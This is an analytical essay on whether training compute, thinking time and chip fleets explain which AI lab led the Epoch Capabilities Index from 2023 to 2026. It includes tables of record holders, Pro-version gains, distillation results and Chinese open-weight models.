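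Pre-training plus reinforcement learning compute is probably the most workable total for comparing models, because outsiders have at least some evidence about both. But a sum counts every FLOP equally. In the earlier example with 100 units of pre-training and 1 of post-training, tripling post-training raises the total by only 2%, but it raises the score as much as tripling pre-training would. Using the two amounts as separate predictors would be better if labs published them.

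### Thinking time

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the user or tester can usually set how much it writes. Each token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 30,000 tokens uses 6e15 FLOP on one question. Answering all of GPQA Diamond would take about 1e18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of a 1e26 FLOP training run. Counting this thinking as training compute would therefore barely increase the total, even though it can have a large effect on the score.

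In a ranking of 1,064 entries in Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is tenth at high effort, with an Elo rating of 2,022, and 27th at low effort, with 1,938. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort is 13th, with 2,003. Which of the two models ranks higher therefore depends on the effort setting, while the training compute behind each stays the same. More thinking doesn't always help, as GPT-5.5 ranks one place higher at medium effort than at high effort.

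OpenAI also offers Pro versions of its models, which spend more computation on each answer. As far as outsiders know, each Pro version uses the same trained model as its standard version. Epoch AI's data include five pairs of Pro and standard versions.

| Model | Standard ECI | Pro ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.06 | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.31 | 155.07 | 1.76 |
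| GPT-5.4 | 156.49 | 158.55 | 2.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.67 | 161.71 | 3.04 |

Each difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, but all five are in the same direction. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 3 points for GPT-5.5 match the gain from roughly doubling training compute, the kind of gap that separates leading labs. Those points also moved OpenAI's entry up to second on the index on 1 September. The standard version would have been fifth, behind Claude Opus 5 and two newer OpenAI models.

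Testers can't easily hold thinking time constant across labs. Epoch AI's earlier data lists thinking budgets of 32,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 59,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but uses labels such as "high" and "xhigh" for OpenAI's models. Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 and GPT-5.1 at "high" scored 150.3, but the labels don't show which of the two had more time to think.

OpenAI's Astra announcement reports each model's best result at any setting, which avoids choosing a budget but ignores the resources used to get that result. A model that takes longer doesn't always score higher than a faster one. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75. Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. On SRE-Bench, where models work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Sol solved 55.9% of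 tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four.

A regression of scores on training compute leaves all of this variation in the residuals, so it matters most among leading models, whose training compute differs little.

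## Which labs led from 2023 to 2026 and how much compute they had

Effort settings and Pro versions can move a model a few places in the rankings, but their effect is too small to hide a strong pattern at the top. If training compute decided which lab came first, the lab with the largest training run would usually have the best model. The history of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since GPT-4 is one way to test this, although most record holders' training compute is a rough guess or unknown.

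### Twenty record holders and the largest runs of their time

All the ECI scores in the table come from the version of the index that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later and have no score in that version. Most of the compute figures and labels come from the data file for Epoch AI's mid-2026 chart of how long each model led. An asterisk marks a figure that Epoch AI derived from benchmark scores in 2025, which makes it weak evidence here.

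The last column has a "No" only where evidence other than a point estimate puts the record holder's training compute well below that of the largest run. This evidence is o1-mini's small size, Epoch AI's upper limit of three times GPT-4's compute for o3, and Epoch AI's conclusion that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5. The Pro versions count as the same trained models as their standard versions.

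| Reached the top | Record holder | ECI | Its training compute (FLOP) and label | Largest known run at the time (FLOP) | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 126.2 | 2.1e25, Likely | GPT-4, 2.1e25 | Yes |
| Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 126.5 | 1.6e25*, Low-precision | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 | Unclear |
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 127.6 | 2.2e25*, Low-precision | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 | Unclear |
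| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 128.8 | 3.8e25*, Low-precision | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 | Unclear |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 130.0 | 2.7e25, Speculative | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 | Unclear |
| Sep 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 136.6 | Probably below 1e25 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 | No |
| Dec 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 142.7 | 4e25, Speculative | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 | Unclear |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 144.6 | No figure, Unknown | GPT-4.5, 3.8e26 | Unclear |
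| Apr 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 147.1 | Below 6.3e25 | GPT-4.5, 3.8e26 | No |
| Jun 2025 | o3-pro (OpenAI) | 147.5 | As o3 | GPT-4.5, 3.8e26 | No |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 | 6.6e25, Speculative | Grok 4, 5.0e26 | No |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 150.3 | As GPT-5 | Grok 4, 5.0e26 | No |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.1 | No figure, Unknown | Grok 4, 5.0e26 | Unclear |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 155.1 | No figure, Likely | Grok 4, 5.0e26 | Unclear |
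| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 156.2 | No figure, Likely | Grok 4, 5.0e26 | Unclear |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 158.6 | No figure, Likely | Grok 4, 5.0e26 | Unclear |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.7 | No figure, Likely | Grok 4, 5.0e26 | Unclear |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 162.5 | No figure, Confident | Grok 4, 5.0e26 | Unclear |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Later version | No figure | Grok 4, 5.0e26, or Astra | Unclear |
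| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Later version | No figure | Grok 4, 5.0e26, or Astra | Unclear |

(Several recent models have a label but no figure. "Confident" for Fable 5 presumably refers to the rest of its entry, because there is no compute estimate to be confident about.)

The record holder definitely had the most compute in only one row, GPT-4's. In five rows it did not have the most, and the other fourteen are too uncertain to judge. If the point estimates are taken at face value, five of those fourteen are also mismatches. The remaining nine have no figure.

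Guessing among half a dozen labs would also produce about one match in six. But the six rows are a poor sample, because all five mismatches fall between September 2024 and October 2025, when OpenAI had a head start in reasoning training, and two of them involve Pro versions of a model that already has a row.

Astra is the most likely second match, because its hardware would allow more compute than Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Fable 5.2 then took the record by a clear margin. Bogaart and colleagues give it a score of 174 under the index's new method, compared with 169 for Astra. Anthropic set this record before starting its next big pre-training run.

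After 2023, the lab that used the most training compute was less often the lab with the most capable model. Epoch AI observed that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. The table fits this fairly well. GPT-5 took about three times as much compute as GPT-4, while Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, took 24 times as much as GPT-4. But the estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are both labelled speculative. Given the size of the errors in estimates with that label, a 7.6-fold gap like the one between these two models would have the right order only about three times in four, so the comparison also relies on Epoch AI's separate reasoning about GPT-5.

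### Where the largest runs ranked

It is easier to start from the largest runs and look up how their models scored, because the compute figures exist.

- Grok 3, from February 2025, took 3.5e26 FLOP in the mid-2026 file (an earlier estimate was 4.6e26) and scored 139.1, which is 3.6 points below o1.
- Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5.0e26 FLOP and scored 146.9, only 0.6 points below o3-pro, but GPT-5 passed both a month later.
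- Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training in mid-2025 with an estimated 5.2e25 FLOP; Meta reportedly discussed abandoning it, and it has no ECI score.

GPT-4.5 did worse than either Grok model. Epoch AI now puts it at 3.8e26 FLOP, well inside the range the hardware suggested and six times Epoch's estimate from benchmark scores. The model scored 137.6, five points below o1, and Transformer describes its release as "widely seen as disappointing". It did set the record among non-reasoning models, so compute predicted the best model of that type, but reasoning models had already overtaken it.

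Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest known run for most of 2024, has no score in the September data, so its rank is unknown. Its compute is also uncertain, and if the true figure were half the estimate, GPT-4o might have had the most compute when it took the record.

### How much the choice of index version matters

A few of the record holders depend on the version of the index. In the mid-2026 file, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, so Fable 5 never leads. In the data Epoch AI used to compare open and closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 156.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex scores 155.9, which would have put Google first for two weeks in early 2026. An older Epoch AI version has Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of GPT-5.2, and the September version has them almost level.

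Claude Fable 5.1 may also have held the record for a day or two. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* dates Astra's release to 3 September, two days after Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1. The table omits Fable 5.1 because its score of 164 comes from a later fit than Fable 5's 162.5, and a refit alone can change a score by a point.

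None of these changes would affect the count of one match and five mismatches, because none of the models involved has a compute figure. Choosing a different index could matter more. Artificial Analysis revised its index on 4 September and still ranked Fable 5.1 first and Astra second, so Astra wouldn't count as a match on that index even if it had the most compute.

The leading lab has changed less often than the leading model. In the table, OpenAI held the record for about 79% of the days from GPT-4's release to 5 December 2026, Anthropic for 17% and Google for 3%. GPT-4 alone led for 352 days, a quarter of the period. No later model has led for 100 days, and Epoch AI puts the median lead at about seven weeks.

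### Does the lab with the most chips lead?

A lab's total computing capacity might predict its rank better than the compute used in its final training run, which is a small part of the total. More capacity lets researchers run more experiments, generate more synthetic data and try more versions of a model before release.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. One H100-equivalent is the raw computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. The unit is rough because, according to Bogaart and colleagues, newer chips can improve much more at serving users than they do in raw speed.

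OpenAI's stock of GPUs at the start of 2025 was roughly equivalent to half a million H100s, which could perform about 1.5e27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization. GPT-5's training compute, an estimated 6.6e25 FLOP, is about 4% of that. A lab that uses so little of its capacity for the final run could double the run without buying more chips, and halving it would free little capacity. Ranking labs by capacity can therefore give quite a different order from ranking them by training compute.

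Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times its quarterly average in 2023. Its computing capacity probably grew even faster, since each dollar bought more compute over time.

Google and Meta have larger fleets than either company, but their models have ranked lower. In the September 2026 data the best models scored as follows:

| Lab | Best model on 1 September 2026 | ECI |
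|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 |

Ranking the labs by fleet size nearly reverses this order. If OpenAI still had more compute than Anthropic, as its higher spending in 2025 suggests, the rank correlation among the four labs is −0.8 or −1, depending on whether Google or Meta had more. Four labs are too few to conclude much from that correlation, but there is no sign that the largest fleet produces the best model.

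The comparison is somewhat unfair to Google and Meta. Both use many of their chips for search, advertising and recommendations, and Google also rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic. A fairer comparison would use the compute each company's AI researchers get, but there are no good public figures for that. Google's best entry in September was a Flash model, one of its smaller, faster models, so the gap may also partly reflect the timing of its releases.

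Between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is AI models, fleet size predicts the leader better. OpenAI had more compute and held the record for most of the time until June 2026. Since then, Anthropic has held it on about 60% of days. Fleet size can't explain most changes in the lead, because a lab needs months or years to overtake a rival in chips, while a new model has taken the record about every seven weeks, sometimes from another model by the same lab.

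At the level of countries, compute and rank do agree. Since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, Bogaart and colleagues report, and every record holder in the table comes from an American company. (Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it.)

### Can a lab with a tenth of the compute catch up?

Epoch AI concluded in an April 2026 essay that a lab with little compute can narrow the gap with the leaders but probably can't close it. Epoch argues that a new method that makes every lab twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged, so such a lab can catch up only through something that helps it more than it helps the leaders.

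It is unclear whether having less compute helps a lab invent better methods. DeepSeek has invented some well-known ones, including MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. Scarcity may even encourage bold ideas, because a small lab loses less when a run fails. But researchers need compute to test whether an idea works at scale, and some inventions help large models more than small ones. Richer labs can also pay more for talent. OpenAI and Google were not short of compute when they developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

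Copying an advance takes less compute than inventing it, and can take only months. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Its version, RoseTTAFold, scored 80% compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, using perhaps half the compute. Several labs built reasoning models within months of o1, in some cases with several times less training compute.

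Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a lab that learned every secret on the day of a rival's release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the rival would keep improving meanwhile. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying worked that well. Rich labs can copy too, most easily from poorer labs that publish their models.

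Distillation is the most promising way to catch up, because only the lab that is behind has a stronger model's outputs to train on. DeepSeek further trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on outputs from its own R1.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
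| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

This took only about 4 billion tokens, from 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each. By the usual formula, training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 8e20 FLOP, a five-thousandth of R1's own training compute, not counting the pre-training the Qwen models had already gone through. MiniMax may have collected far more tokens from Claude. Anthropic alleges at least 10 million exchanges, which would be at least 100 billion tokens if each had around 10,000.

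Epoch AI finds that distillation saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA and orders of magnitude on MATH, so it is risky to generalise from either test. The smallest model in the table keeps most of the teacher's ability at MATH but scores close to chance on GPQA, perhaps because a small model can learn methods more easily than it can store facts.

Two examples cover a wider range of tests, though neither isolates the gain from distillation. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the full-size models they were distilled from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. The ECI shows a clearer gap, with GPT-5 at 150.0 and GPT-5 mini at 145.9.

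Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times". If that means by a factor of three to five, the lab effectively has two to three times less compute than the leader. Ho and colleagues' slope implies 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, so the lab would score 3 to 5 points below the leader.

The essay lists several reasons the gain could be smaller. Very small models can't learn everything a large teacher model has learned, and distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than on other work. The leading labs could restrict access to their best models. Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning, so a lab that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task still has to build its own practice environments.

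### The case from Chinese open-weight models

Chinese models with downloadable weights are the best evidence that Epoch AI underrates labs with little compute. Their developers publish enough information for others to make reasonable estimates of compute, and these estimates are very low given how well the models score.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) and label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
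| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0e26, Speculative | 146.9 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8e24, Likely | 144.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6e25, Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2e24, Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8e24, Likely | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7e24, Likely | 149.2 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 beat Grok 4 with about 1/86 as much compute, and came within two points of GPT-5 with about a tenth as much as GPT-5 used. Kimi K2.5 appeared nearly six months after GPT-5, so part of its efficiency comes from progress shared by all labs. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the rate of progress, better methods would have cut the compute needed to match GPT-5 by a factor of about 2.3 in that time. After adjusting for this progress and for Kimi K2.5's slightly lower score, a lab as efficient as OpenAI would still have needed about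 1.8e25 FLOP to match it, three times what Moonshot used.

That advantage of about three is rough because the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and the rate of progress is uncertain. It is also close to what Epoch AI's argument implies for a lab that learns from its rivals. The ranking of 1 September 2026 provides a stronger objection. Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, was statistically tied with the best models from Google, xAI and Meta, even though all three companies had far more compute.

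The gap between Chinese labs and first place has widened and narrowed but has not closed. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking was 2.7 points behind the record when it came out in July 2025, and GPT-5 nearly doubled the gap two weeks later. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April 2026, the best Chinese model was almost 11 points behind. Kimi K3 cut the gap to about 5 points in July 2026.

These scores may also overstate the Chinese models' abilities. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise harder for benchmarks, in which case the true gap is wider than the index suggests. If a model was trained on Claude's or GPT's outputs, its FLOP count also leaves out the teacher model's compute. This matters for predicting which lab can lead, because training on a stronger model's outputs lets a lab follow that model with very little compute, but the method stops working once there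 is no stronger model to follow.

The training figures don't test Epoch AI's claim directly, because its essay is mostly about a company's total compute. Kimi K2.5 may have used a tenth of GPT-5's training compute, but without figures for Moonshot's fleet, its total compute could be much more or much less than a tenth of OpenAI's. The available evidence supports Epoch AI's claim about first place, since no Chinese lab has held it, but counts against any broader claim that having a tenth of the compute keeps a lab out of the leading group.

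### When the best model pays for the chips

A lab with a leading model attracts customers and investors, and it spends much of their money on compute. Capability therefore increases compute as well as resulting from it, and a correlation between the size of labs' chip fleets and their models' rankings can't separate the two effects.

Suppose two labs, A and B, each spend $1 billion on compute in the first year. A finds a better training method, and its model scores 3 points higher than B's. The next year A has $4 billion in revenue and B has $1 billion, and each spends all of it on compute. If both use the same share of their compute for training, A's next model gets four times as much as B's, which is worth about 5.4 points at the slope used above. A then leads by 8.4 points, provided it has kept its training method to itself.

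In the second year, A had four times B's compute and led by 8.4 points. Of that lead, 3 points came directly from the method and 5.4 came from compute, which A could afford only because of the method. Someone who looked only at that year might credit compute with the whole lead. If an investor gave B an extra $3 billion that year, B would close most but not all of the gap.

A model's ranking can't affect the compute used in its own training run, because the run ends before anyone can test the model. The run's budget still depends on how earlier models did. Reverse causation is a bigger problem for figures on a lab's total compute, especially when a researcher compares this year's total with a ranking that includes last year's models.

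The computing capacity that Anthropic and OpenAI added later can't explain their earlier leads. Anthropic first took the ECI record in February 2024, after spending $433 million on compute over the previous year. Most of the computing power it has today came later. OpenAI took the record with GPT-4 in March 2023 and had about sixteen times as much capacity in 2025 as in 2023. This doesn't prove that the records brought in the money for this growth, because investors were backing many AI companies at the time.

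Companies that could buy chips without already having the best model provide a fairer test. Google and Meta could pay for chips with advertising revenue, and xAI could raise money from investors who backed Elon Musk before the company had a product. If compute were enough for first place, these three should have led often. Google has held the record for about 3% of the time since GPT-4, and Meta and xAI have never held it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the three also differ from OpenAI and Anthropic in other ways. Money did get xAI close to the top, though. The company was founded in 2023, and two years later Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the record.
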